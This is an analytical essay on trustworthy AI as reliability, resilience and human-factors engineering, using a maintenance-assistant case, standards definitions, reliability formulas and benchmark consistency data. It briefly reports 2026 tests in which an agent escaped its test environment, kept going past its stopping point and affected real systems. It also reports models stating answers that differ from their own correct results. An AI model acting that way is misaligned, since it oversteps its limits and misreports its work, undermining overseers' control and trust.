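# Trustworthy AI as Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors, and Whether Robustness Is Enough

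## What trustworthy AI means and how three engineering disciplines were combined

Engineers, standards bodies and regulators call an AI system trustworthy when people can justifiably rely on it. Much of the work on trustworthy AI concerns fairness, privacy or explanation. One strand comes from reliability engineering, the discipline behind the safety record of power plants and aircraft. Reliability engineers propose to treat an AI system much like any other complex machine, by counting its failures, planning for its recovery, and regarding the people who build and use it as part of the system.

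*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a case that this approach has to handle. An AI assistant for maintenance work retrieves a superseded procedure, and its language model, the component that generates text, presents the procedure as current. A technician accepts it and does the wrong thing to the machine, yet no individual component appears to have failed. This could happen if the search returned a document that matched the query, the model summarised the document accurately, and the technician followed the instructions as written. A log of the session would then show a series of successful operations and a bad outcome.

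Pan and colleagues argue that interactions among components can determine how reliable the whole system is. An updated document collection, an ambiguous prompt or an overly broad permission can undermine a model that is capable on its own. But whether the assistant failed depends on the function specified for it beforehand. It did its job if that function was to find the best-matching document and summarise it faithfully, but not if it was to give the technician the procedure now in force.

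### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude that people have towards a system, while trustworthiness is the property of a system that justifies relying on it for a given purpose, whether or not anyone does. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately uses the word "trustworthy" because people may trust systems that do not deserve it. One of his examples is Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose name, "Autopilot", suggests more capability than the car has and can encourage drivers to pay less attention. People can also distrust a system that deserves their trust, as when hospital staff ignore a well-tested alarm because the previous model went off all the time.

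The words "for a given purpose" also matter, because the maintenance assistant might be trustworthy for locating manuals but not for deciding which one is in force.

The official definitions are close to this one, though not identical. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published as TS 5723 by the international standards bodies ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" is useful because it requires evidence that other people can check. "Expectations" is less reliable as a standard, because users may expect too little of a system or expect something it wasn't designed to do. The entry on dependability in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, is closer to the sense used here, because it describes a dependable item as one in which there is "justified confidence".

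The main reference in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check.

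NIST warns against addressing these characteristics one at a time, because improving one can weaken another and because trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". NIST is now revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's opening page, the White House asked in July 2025 for the removal of references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The requested removals don't affect the engineering terms. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), which outlines NIST's planned guidance for power, water and similar services, keeps the characteristics as the 2023 text defines them.

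### Reliability, resilience, robustness and validity

All the engineering terms depend on a specification, meaning the stated function, tolerances and conditions against which engineers judge a system. A failure is a departure from expected performance, so engineers can't count failures until someone has specified that performance.

NIST adopts the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a stated interval and in stated conditions. The wording comes from the IEC's dictionary, Electropedia, whose notes explain how to specify the interval and conditions. The interval may be calendar time, operating cycles or distance travelled, as long as the units are clear. The conditions include the mode of operation, the level of stress, the environment and the maintenance regime. Engineers measure reliability as the probability that the system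 gets through the interval without failing. For an AI system, the conditions must also include who uses it and what they type or show to it. A reliability claim applies only within the specified range of users, inputs and conditions, which engineers call the operating envelope.

ISO/IEC defines resilience as a system's ability to keep its "functions and structure" through internal and external change, and to degrade in a controlled way if it cannot keep them all. NIST also describes it more simply, as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Here, resilience combines both definitions and means the ability to limit, survive and recover from failures and disturbances once they occur.

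Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". ISO/IEC adapted this definition from an older AI vocabulary, changing "any circumstances" to "a variety of circumstances". No machine maintains its performance in all circumstances, so the change made the definition possible to meet, but it also made it empty until someone lists the circumstances. Robustness here therefore means stable behaviour under a *stated* range of changes to inputs or conditions. NIST goes further and wants a robust system to minimise harm even in unexpected settings, a worthy aim but hard to test.

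The maintenance assistant shows how these properties differ. It is reliable if it gets through a year of ordinary queries with few failures. It is resilient if, when the document server crashes, it warns its users, falls back on a stored manual and later recovers. It is robust if rewording a query leaves its answer unchanged. A robust assistant can still be wrong, because if its library is out of date, it will give every technician the same superseded procedure, however they phrase the question.

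Human factors is the study of how people's abilities, errors and habits affect a system they build, supervise or use. It is a field, whereas reliability and resilience are properties of a system, which may be why ISO/IEC do not list it among the characteristics of trustworthiness. The nearest entries are usability, which is about whether specified users can achieve specified goals, and controllability, which is about whether a person can intervene. Neither quite covers a technician who finds the assistant usable but believes it when it is wrong.

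The remaining term is validity, on which most of the later argument depends. Engineers distinguish two kinds of checking. Electropedia defines *verification* (2024) as confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils "specified requirements", and *validation* (2024) as confirmation that it fulfils the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* reproduces: "am I building the right product?" for validation, and "am I building the product right?" for verification. Teaching notes from the University of Sussex add that verification needs no subjective judgement if the specification is precise enough, whereas validation can be extremely subjective because someone has to judge how well the system meets a real need.

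The assistant in the example could pass verification against a specification for matching and summarising documents, but it would fail validation for its owners' intended use, safe maintenance.

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a single characteristic, calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. On NIST's account, a system that consistently meets the wrong specification therefore fails this basic condition. NIST gives less guidance on how to determine what an intended use requires. It suggests that subject-matter experts help match tests to deployment conditions, and it leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

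### How Mishra and colleagues join the disciplines

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest attempt to bring these ideas to AI as one programme. Its six authors include specialists in AI policy, risk analysis and nuclear-style safety assessment. The fields they draw on have separate histories. IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional association, dates the systematic development of reliability engineering to the mid-twentieth century, when industry and defence came to depend on complex electronics. The IEC formed its reliability committee in 1965. Mishra and colleagues trace human reliability analysis to efforts during the Second World War to prevent mistakes in complex fighter aircraft. They take their resilience measures from work on how physical infrastructure recovers from multiple hazards.

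Mishra and colleagues divide an AI system into five subsystems: data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people. They assign reliability engineering to the period before deployment, to prevent failures, and resilience engineering to the period after it, to survive failures and recover from them. Human factors apply in both periods, since developers make mistakes while building a system and users make mistakes while operating it. The table condenses their scheme for each subsystem. "Drift" means that the data arriving in use, or the relationships within them, have changed from those in the training data. "Poisoning" means that an attacker has planted corrupt data.

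| Subsystem | Reliability work before deployment | Resilience work after deployment | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Integrity checks, validation | Coping with drift | Drift in a self-driving car's data feed |
| Model | Robustness tests, validation | Coping with attacks and poisoning | A language model misinterprets its input |
| Computing | Capacity planning, load tests | Coping with downtime, scaling up | A cloud outage hits an online shop's AI |
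| Software | Debugging, code review | Patches and bug fixes | A software interface fails in a healthcare system |
| People | Analysis of likely errors during development | Coping with misuse and cognitive biases | Misuse of a predictive-policing system |

Engineers work from the top down, first mapping the architecture of the whole system. They then list the ways each component could fail and what would follow, a procedure known as failure modes and effects analysis. They also draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure of the whole system back to combinations of failures in its parts. After release, they monitor each component for early signs of trouble and schedule maintenance before it breaks down. This practice, called prognostics and health management, comes from industrial machinery, and Mishra and colleagues use it to connect the other steps.

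The periods before and after release overlap more than the table suggests. AI developers release new versions constantly, and each is supposed to outperform the last. Mishra and colleagues call this a "better than new" repairable system, a term from reliability engineering. Developers use what they learn from monitoring one version in the reliability work on the next, so deployment and development run in parallel. Some measures also belong to both periods. For example, a developer builds a watermark into an image generator before release so that people can identify fakes afterwards. Mishra and colleagues compare such built-in safeguards to IKEA furniture, whose parts are shaped so that nobody can put them together wrongly. They urge developers to build in safeguards early because changes become more expensive, and control over the design weaker, as a project goes on.

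The scheme is attractive because it gives every team a task and defines failure broadly. Mishra and colleagues count as downtime any period in which a system produces incorrect or unreliable outputs, even if every server is running, so the superseded procedure would qualify as a failure. Placing that failure in the table is harder. The stale document belongs to data, the false presentation of it as current to the model, and the technician's acceptance of it to people, and someone analyzing each component separately could judge all three tolerable.

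Mishra and colleagues' longer list of failure modes includes misinterpretation by language models, inability to adapt to changes of context, and users' misunderstanding of outputs. They propose detecting these failures with relevance scores and similar metrics. But a relevance score only works if someone has already decided what the relevant answer is, and they leave the definition of failure to each domain. That is reasonable for a general framework, but it means that the hardest part of the maintenance case, knowing that "correct" meant "currently in force", has to be done before the framework can be applied.

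Mishra and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits of their approach. They accept that trustworthiness is broader than reliability and includes transparency, fairness and security. They also say that traditional measures are not sufficient on their own for language models. When they match the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI with available metrics, they find no technical metrics for accountability or human well-being. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the same approach, with the caveat that reliability engineering is not a cure-all. Less deliberately, Mishra and colleagues sometimes treat users' confidence as part of what they are measuring. This is a weakness because confidence is trust, and the Autopilot example shows how little trust can reveal about the machine.

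### Other foundations: oversight and resilience

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had proposed a different combination four years earlier, called "reliable, safe and trustworthy". Reliability comes from technical practices such as audit trails, benchmark tests and continuous review of data quality. Safety comes from management, through leaders committed to it, staff who feel invited to report problems, and boards that review near misses. Trustworthiness comes from independent oversight by regulators, standards bodies, auditors and insurers. Shneiderman's main departure from Mishra and colleagues is to look for trustworthiness largely in the institutions around the system, while they look for it mainly in measurements of the system and its components.

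Shneiderman also treats human control and automation as separate axes, so a system can have high levels of both. An influential 1978 scale reflected the common assumption that more automation means less human control. It ran from full human control to full computer control, and designers had to pick a point on it. Shneiderman argues that designers should aim for high levels of both when tasks are complex and poorly understood. He accepts high automation with little human control for airbags, which must deploy too quickly for a person to intervene, and the reverse for pianos, which people want to learn to play themselves. As a warning, he cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that an automatic flight-control function could not fail, left it out of the manual, and did not train pilots to override it.

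His advice would probably improve the maintenance assistant. The screen would show the technician each procedure's date and status, and an audit trail would let reviewers find the outdated document afterwards. This is a good remedy as long as the technician has a reason to check the date and status.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, July 2026) instead defines trustworthiness as resilience, which Mishra and colleagues confine mostly to the period after deployment. It surveys agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions with software tools, in power grids, vehicles and robots, supercomputing and communication networks. By this definition, such a system is trustworthy to the extent that it foresees disturbances, holds up under them, recovers afterwards and adjusts, while staying within acceptable operating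 limits. Robustness and reliability together form one of five dimensions of trustworthiness. The others are safety, transparency, accountability, and privacy and security.

This account comes closest to the maintenance case, because Al-Refai and colleagues count gaps in the specification among the disturbances. They draw on Safety of the Intended Functionality, a car industry standard for hazards that arise even though every part works as designed. But a specification gap is harder to detect than a server crash. If all of a system's alarms come from its specification, a gap in that specification won't trigger any of them, and people can't recover from a disturbance they haven't detected. Al-Refai and colleagues do ask that systems detect when they have left the conditions they were designed for, which helps if someone thought to describe those conditions. In the maintenance case, someone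 would have had to write down that the library must be current and give the assistant a way to check.

### Semantic correctness and the question

The problem with the superseded procedure was a failure of *semantic correctness*. A system is semantically correct on a given occasion when its reading of its situation matches the situation and its reading of its task matches what people meant. The literature has no settled definition of the phrase, so this one is a stipulation. "Reading" is shorthand for whatever internal state or classification drives the system's output, and implies nothing about whether the machine understands anything.

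Either half can fail without the other. The first half concerns the environment, and it failed when the assistant took an obsolete document for a current one. The second half concerns intention. Suppose the library is fully up to date and the technician asks for the quickest way to get a pump running again. The assistant replies with a genuine, current procedure that engineers use on a test bench to bypass the safety cut-out. It has made no mistake about the documents, but it has taken "quickest" literally, when the technician meant the quickest way that is safe on a working site.

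Programmers use the phrase differently. They commonly call a program semantically correct when it computes what its specification requires, rather than merely following the grammar of the programming language. In the terms above, that is verification, almost the opposite of the sense intended here. Some AI practitioners use the phrase for an output that means the same as a reference answer, such as a database query that is worded differently from the reference query but returns the same rows. This use assumes the reference answer is right, but in the maintenance case the reference answer was out of date.

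Semantic correctness also partly overlaps with two terms from the standards. Accuracy, which ISO/IEC define as closeness to true or accepted values, covers much of the half about the environment but little of the half about intention. Validity covers both in principle, but people usually establish it for a type of system and an intended use, before or between periods of service, so a validated assistant can still misread a particular request.

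Here, *technical robustness* means reliability, resilience and robustness measured against a specification. Suppose a system is technically robust and its designers have done the human-factors work on the people who build and use it. Is relying on it for its purpose then justified, or does that also require evidence that it interprets its situation and task correctly?

The question of whether technical robustness is enough for trustworthiness becomes trivial if the specification requires the system to read everything correctly, because robustness then suffices by definition. It is also trivial if "trustworthy" is defined to include correct reading, because robustness then cannot suffice. The question is more interesting for specifications that engineers can actually write down and test in advance. Reliability engineers are already broadening these. Pan and colleagues want the definition of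 failure to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools, as well as wrong outcomes. "The procedure now in force" seems possible to specify, given a dated register of procedures and a rule to consult it, but "what the technician meant by quickest" looks much harder.

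## Reliability and what counts as a failure

Suppose the owners of the maintenance assistant specify that when a technician asks for a procedure, the assistant must return the one currently in force. Reliability engineers can then measure how well it does so. Mishra and colleagues apply four such measures from classical reliability theory to AI.

### The basic quantities

Let T be the time until the assistant first fails. Its reliability at time t is the probability that it has not failed by then:

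R(t) = P(T > t)

If R(30 days) is 0.9, the assistant has a 90% chance of getting through a month without handing anyone a superseded procedure.

The hazard rate is the risk of failing in the next moment, given that the system has survived so far. It is written h(t) = f(t)/R(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the failure time. For machinery, a plot of the hazard rate often looks like a bathtub. The rate starts high as manufacturing defects show up, drops and stays low for years, then climbs as parts wear out.

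Mean time between failures applies to systems that people repair and put back into service. An assistant that fails four times in 2,000 hours of operation has a mean time between failures of 500 hours. If the hazard rate is constant, the probability of running for t hours without a failure is R(t) = e^(−t/500). At 500 hours this is only 37%, so the mean is not a period in which the assistant can be expected to run without failing.

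For systems that act only when called on, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the number of failed demands divided by the total number of demands. This measure suits the assistant rather well. Four failures in 20,000 queries gives a probability of 0.0002.

### Multiplying the parts

To get from the parts of an AI system to the whole, Mishra and colleagues multiply the reliabilities of their five subsystems:

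R(system) = R(data) × R(model) × R(computing) × R(software) × R(human)

If each of the five parts fails one time in a hundred, the system's reliability is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, which means it fails about one time in twenty.

This is correct only if the system needs every part to work and the parts fail independently. Mishra and colleagues state the independence assumption and accept that highly integrated systems may need closer treatment. Most AI systems are highly integrated. In the maintenance case, the technician's reliability depends on what the model displays. A technician who acts correctly 99% of the time with good instructions may do much worse with bad ones, so 0.99 is the wrong number to multiply by when the model has erred.

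Shared causes can move the result in either direction. If bad updates to the document library cause every failure of all five parts, the parts always fail together, and the system's reliability is 0.99. If their failures never coincide, it is 0.95. So for a chain of parts that must all work, multiplying their reliabilities gives a figure close to the worst case, and that figure is too low when the failures share a cause.

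Engineers make a dangerous mistake when they add a backup and assume it fails independently of the original system. Suppose a second model checks the first, and each misses one error in a hundred. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only once in 10,000. But if whatever causes the first model to miss an error also causes the second to miss it, the rate stays at one in a hundred, which is a hundred times higher than the engineers calculated.

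Language models seem to share weaknesses. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants produced 11 failures between them. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. They also describe a driving simulation in which researchers injected errors into a car's object-detection and localisation modules. A statistical model in which one module's errors could trigger another's fitted the results better than models that treated each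 module separately.

The product formula also leaves out failures that occur when every component meets its own specification, as may have happened in the maintenance case. The product is then 1 even though the job went wrong, and better data on dependence would not change this.

### Drift, new versions and exposure

The interval and the conditions in a reliability claim both need rethinking for AI. A model's parameters don't wear out with running hours as a pump does. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) therefore suggest measuring exposure in miles for self-driving cars, use cycles for whole systems, and calls for individual algorithms. Pan and colleagues add task-hours and tool calls for agents. The unit can change the impression a figure gives. An agent that fails on one in 1,000 tool calls will fail on about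 18% of its tasks if each task takes 200 calls and a single failed call ruins the task. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) doubt that time means much for generative systems such as chatbots that write code, and would rather measure how often the output is wrong.

The conditions matter because an AI system can get worse while its software stays the same. A fraud detector loses accuracy as criminals change their methods. Mishra and colleagues propose a "mean time to data drift". To estimate it, engineers would use statistical tests to compare incoming data with the training data, and record how long after each release the two diverge. This works when the change shows up in the incoming data. It would not help the maintenance assistant, because technicians' queries look the same the day before and the day after a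 manufacturer withdraws a procedure.

New versions complicate the record further. Pan and colleagues treat retraining, a revised policy or a tighter permission as a repair, and want engineers to compare failure rates before and after it. Since a repair may also break something, evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Users don't always choose when the version changes. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they excluded the older model. A business that had tested Gemini 3.5 Flash would have been switched to a model it had never tested.

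### What Pan and colleagues require

Pan and colleagues require a reliability claim to come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. Without these, nobody can check a claim such as "the assistant is 99.9% reliable". The envelope has to cover users, inputs, the tools the system relies on, and the drift and attacks it should expect. The evidence has to combine tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards, and it expires when the conditions materially change.

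They sort failures into four levels:

- **Component:** a part fails in the ordinary sense, as when a model makes a wrong prediction or a retrieval system breaks.
- **Operational loop:** each output looks plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, skips a check or asks for help too late.
- **Conduct:** the agent's actions breach its authorisation, or rules on honesty, privacy or safety.
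- **Network and governance:** the fault lies in how several agents are connected, or in how people oversee them.

One incident can involve all four. Pan and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity tests in 2026 in which an agent found a way out of its test environment, kept going after it should have stopped, and affected real systems. The people running the tests had too little oversight to prevent it. The superseded procedure is as hard to classify here as it is among Mishra and colleagues' subsystems, because it could be a retrieval failure or a skipped check in the loop.

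Pan and colleagues' most demanding requirement is that the intermediate steps generative models often write before an answer be sound given the available information, grounded in checked sources, and consistent from one run to the next. They count a correct answer that follows from an invalid argument as a failure, but consider it a success if the system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the question to a person.

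There is a good case for checking an agent's steps as well as its answer. An agent that reaches the right answer by luck may not do so next time, and a wrong step may already have triggered an action. But checking the steps is difficult, because a model can write a fluent justification that had little to do with how it reached its answer. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a check on whether the written steps determined the answer can't serve as a certificate. A model can also work out the correct result and then write down a different one. Kelly and colleagues found this in 42 of 132 cases in which models made mistakes while carrying out simple text procedures.

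Sound reasoning might not have saved the technician either. If the library held only the old procedure and did not mark it as withdrawn, the assistant could have reasoned correctly from a real document and still given the wrong instructions.

### A worked case: disengagements in California

To show how their programme works, Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements that four companies reported from tests of self-driving cars on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement occurs when a car leaves autonomous mode and the driver takes over. The data illustrate how much a conclusion can depend on the method, but they are too old to show how safe such cars are now.

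Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile of the four companies. It reported the most in total, 224, but it also drove much further than the others. Pan and colleagues then estimated how each company's rate changed from month to month. In the table, a negative slope means fewer disengagements per mile over time.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Slope | Standard error |
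|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −0.021 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −0.072 | 0.012 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −0.146 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | +0.008 | 0.023 |

A fall of 2.1% a month would add up to nearly 40% over the two years, so it matters whether Waymo's trend was real. The simplest error model, the Poisson model, treats disengagements as independent events, so the monthly counts should vary by a predictable amount. Under this model, the standard error of Waymo's slope is 0.011, which puts the slope about 1.9 standard errors below zero. This looks like a slow improvement, but the evidence is borderline.

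But the variance of Waymo's counts was about twice what the Poisson model predicts. Disengagements may have clustered in certain months, or the mix of routes may have changed. A quasi-Poisson model allows for the extra variation by widening the standard error, here to 0.016. The slope is still −0.021, but it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, too few to distinguish it from no change. Pan and colleagues conclude that it was more honest to keep monitoring Waymo than to report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain statistically significant after the correction.

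Counting disengagements as failures deserves as much scrutiny as the choice of error model. The count leaves out dangerous behavior by the car if the driver doesn't take over, and it includes takeovers by nervous drivers whose cars were coping well. Zheng and colleagues contrast this definition with that of another group of researchers, who counted errors in the car's perception system, and a car could improve by one definition while getting worse by the other.

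### Success once and success every time

AI developers usually report how often a system succeeds on a single attempt. For a system that people use every day, the chance that it succeeds every time may matter more. If a system succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Reliability over repeated runs also depends on whether failures are independent from one run to the next. One agent might have a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both would score about 90% on a single run. Over eight runs of each task, the first would succeed every time on about 43% of tasks and the second on 90%.

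Real systems fall between these extremes. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test published in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, but it completed only 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims. *Humanity's First Exam* requires a model to get all 16 attempts right, four on each of the four variants in a family. The last column of the table shows the result expected if attempts were independent and had the same average success rate.

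| Test and model | One attempt | Every attempt | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (of 8) | 2% |
| Business tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (of 20) | 0.03% |
| Business tasks, Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (of 20) | under 0.01% |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% (of 16) | 70% |

The models did far better than they would have if their failures were independent, because the failures concentrate on particular tasks. That is partly good news, since engineers can find those tasks and fix the failures or keep the agent away from them. On average across their 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to these tasks and about half to tasks that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

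Models can also rank differently when they are scored on consistency. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents on unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five attempts on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five attempts on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A team might therefore prefer Claude if it can check several attempts and keep the best, but GPT if it needs the first attempt to be right. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests long sequences of software requests, found that the success rates of 19 models ranged from 85% to 92% when one success in five tries was enough, but from 42% to 86% when all five had to succeed. The leading models' scores were only 2 to 4 percentage points lower for all five runs than for a single run, so inconsistency on these tasks was mostly a problem for weaker models.

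*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that an all-attempts score is still an average over tasks. An update that fixes ten tasks and breaks ten others could leave the score unchanged, so the paper compares versions task by task.

### Measuring more than success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in total. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts. Robustness covers whether an agent still performs well despite tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm follows. The overall score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare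 catastrophe.

They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks that involve web browsing and files. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and deliberately made tools fail. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate. Users would also want to know which particular tasks an agent will fail, but on GAIA the newer models were no better at predicting this.

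Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one agent design on each, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Newer results also suggest faster improvement. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got every attempt right in 50% of families, and its successor, Fable 5.2, did so in 74%. These results may be compatible with Rabanser and colleagues' findings, since Fable's single-attempt accuracy also rose, and they designed their measures to separate reliability from accuracy.

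Because of that separation, an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect outcome-consistency score. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its score is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when it succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. A maintenance assistant that gave every technician the same superseded procedure would therefore have perfect outcome consistency on that task. Predictable failures are easier to manage once someone has found them, so counting them as consistent isn't a mistake, but the score doesn't measure whether the behaviour is right.

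### How much failure-free testing can show

For dangerous tasks, the question is often whether failures are rare enough. Suppose the assistant's owners want to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 queries. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. They need enough trials that a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

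(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The rule of thumb is three divided by the target rate. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. Showing that by flying alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. Aircraft certification therefore also relies on analysis of the design and on controls over how engineers develop it.

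Even for software, thirty thousand trials can be slow to run and provide less evidence than expected. At 200 queries a day they would take five months, and a new version of the model could arrive before they finished. Repeating the same questions adds little evidence. Kelly and colleagues ran each model 3,264 times, but on only 544 distinct prompts. If a model always responded the same way to the same prompt, a perfect score would show a failure rate below about 1 in 180, and only for prompts like those. The researchers deliberately chose unrepresentative prompts, keeping only those that at least one model had got wrong during development. A single human rater answered 91% of the original questions correctly, so they weren't trivial for people either.

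The grader's error rate also has to be lower than the target failure rate. When Kelly and colleagues audited the model that marked their test, they found that about 0.3% of all attempts were answers the model had marked wrong but that were possibly right or at least defensible. That rate is good for a benchmark, but it is 30 times the failure rate that the assistant's owners are trying to rule out.

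### Who decides what counts

Rabanser and colleagues concede that the classical definition of reliability doesn't transfer neatly to agents. The definition requires an agreed notion of failure, a known distribution of demands and fixed operating conditions, and agents that browse the web on open-ended instructions have none of these. The researchers therefore present their measures as a working substitute. In practice, whoever builds the test decides what counts as a failure, which demands the agent faces and under what conditions it operates.

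Li and colleagues, for example, judge an agent by the final state of the company's database and by any side effects. An agent that updates the wrong customer's record fails, even if it reports success. This is stricter and more useful than judging the agent's message, but it depends on Li and colleagues having correctly worked out what the database should contain, and benchmarks can get this wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. The agents' confidence also appeared better justified, because the faulty key had made some of them look overconfident when they were sure of answers that were in fact correct.

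Even with a correct answer key, evaluators have to decide how to score an agent that declines to answer. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because they think a model should not refuse harmless questions. This lowers Claude Opus 5.5's score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Pan and colleagues would count a refusal as a success if the model had good evidence that its answer might be wrong.

These choices are all reasonable, but each partly determines the result before the first trial. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user never intended. The maintenance assistant could be an example. Under the narrower specification, matching and summarising documents, its supplier could truthfully report 30,000 queries without a failure, while the maintenance department counts several hundred failures in the same log.

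## Resilience and failures that nobody notices

Reliability engineers measure how often a system fails. The people who depend on it also need to know how far its performance falls when it fails and how soon it recovers. Suppose the maintenance assistant's document server crashes at noon and recovers at two, and technicians make do with stored manuals in between.

### Curves of failure and recovery

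Engineers plot performance over time in such an episode as a resilience curve. The line runs level, drops after a disruption and climbs back, though not always to where it started. In the original version from 2003, performance dropped instantly and recovered in a roughly straight line, so the loss formed a triangle. Later versions allow for slow collapses, long plateaus and incomplete repairs.

Ayyub (2014), in *Systems Resilience for Multihazard Environments*, distinguishes brittle failure (a sudden collapse), ductile failure (a gradual decline) and graceful failure (a controlled reduction that keeps part of the service going). Ayyub, a civil engineer, later joined Mishra and colleagues in applying this scheme to AI. A model that crashes has failed in a brittle way. Ductile failure, which developers can easily miss, occurs when a model loses accuracy as the world grows less like its training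 data. Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence*, point out that ordinary accuracy scores measure performance only on the test data, not over time.

*Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021) reviewed 273 publications and found that engineers plot three kinds of measure on the vertical axis: availability (how much of the system works), productivity (how much service it delivers) and quality (how good the service is). Availability is the most common and usually the easiest to model. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. After an earthquake, for example, every household may still have water while the tank that supplies them is draining, a problem that appears on a curve of the water level but not on one of customers served.

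For the maintenance assistant, availability could be whether the server responds, productivity could be the number of queries it answers, and quality could be the share of answers that give the current procedure. If the assistant gave the superseded procedure, only the quality curve would fall.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Ayyub's formula, which Mishra and colleagues adopt, condenses the curve into a single score:

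Re = (Ti + F·ΔTf + R·ΔTr) / (Ti + ΔTf + ΔTr)

- Ti is the time the system runs normally before the incident.
- ΔTf is the duration of the failure, from the incident until recovery begins.
- ΔTr is the duration of the recovery.
- F is the failure profile. It divides the area under the actual performance curve during the failure by the area under Q, the performance expected without the incident. It is 0 if the system delivers nothing and 1 if it loses nothing.
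- R is the same ratio for the recovery period (and has nothing to do with the reliability function R(t)). It can exceed 1 if the system comes back better than before.

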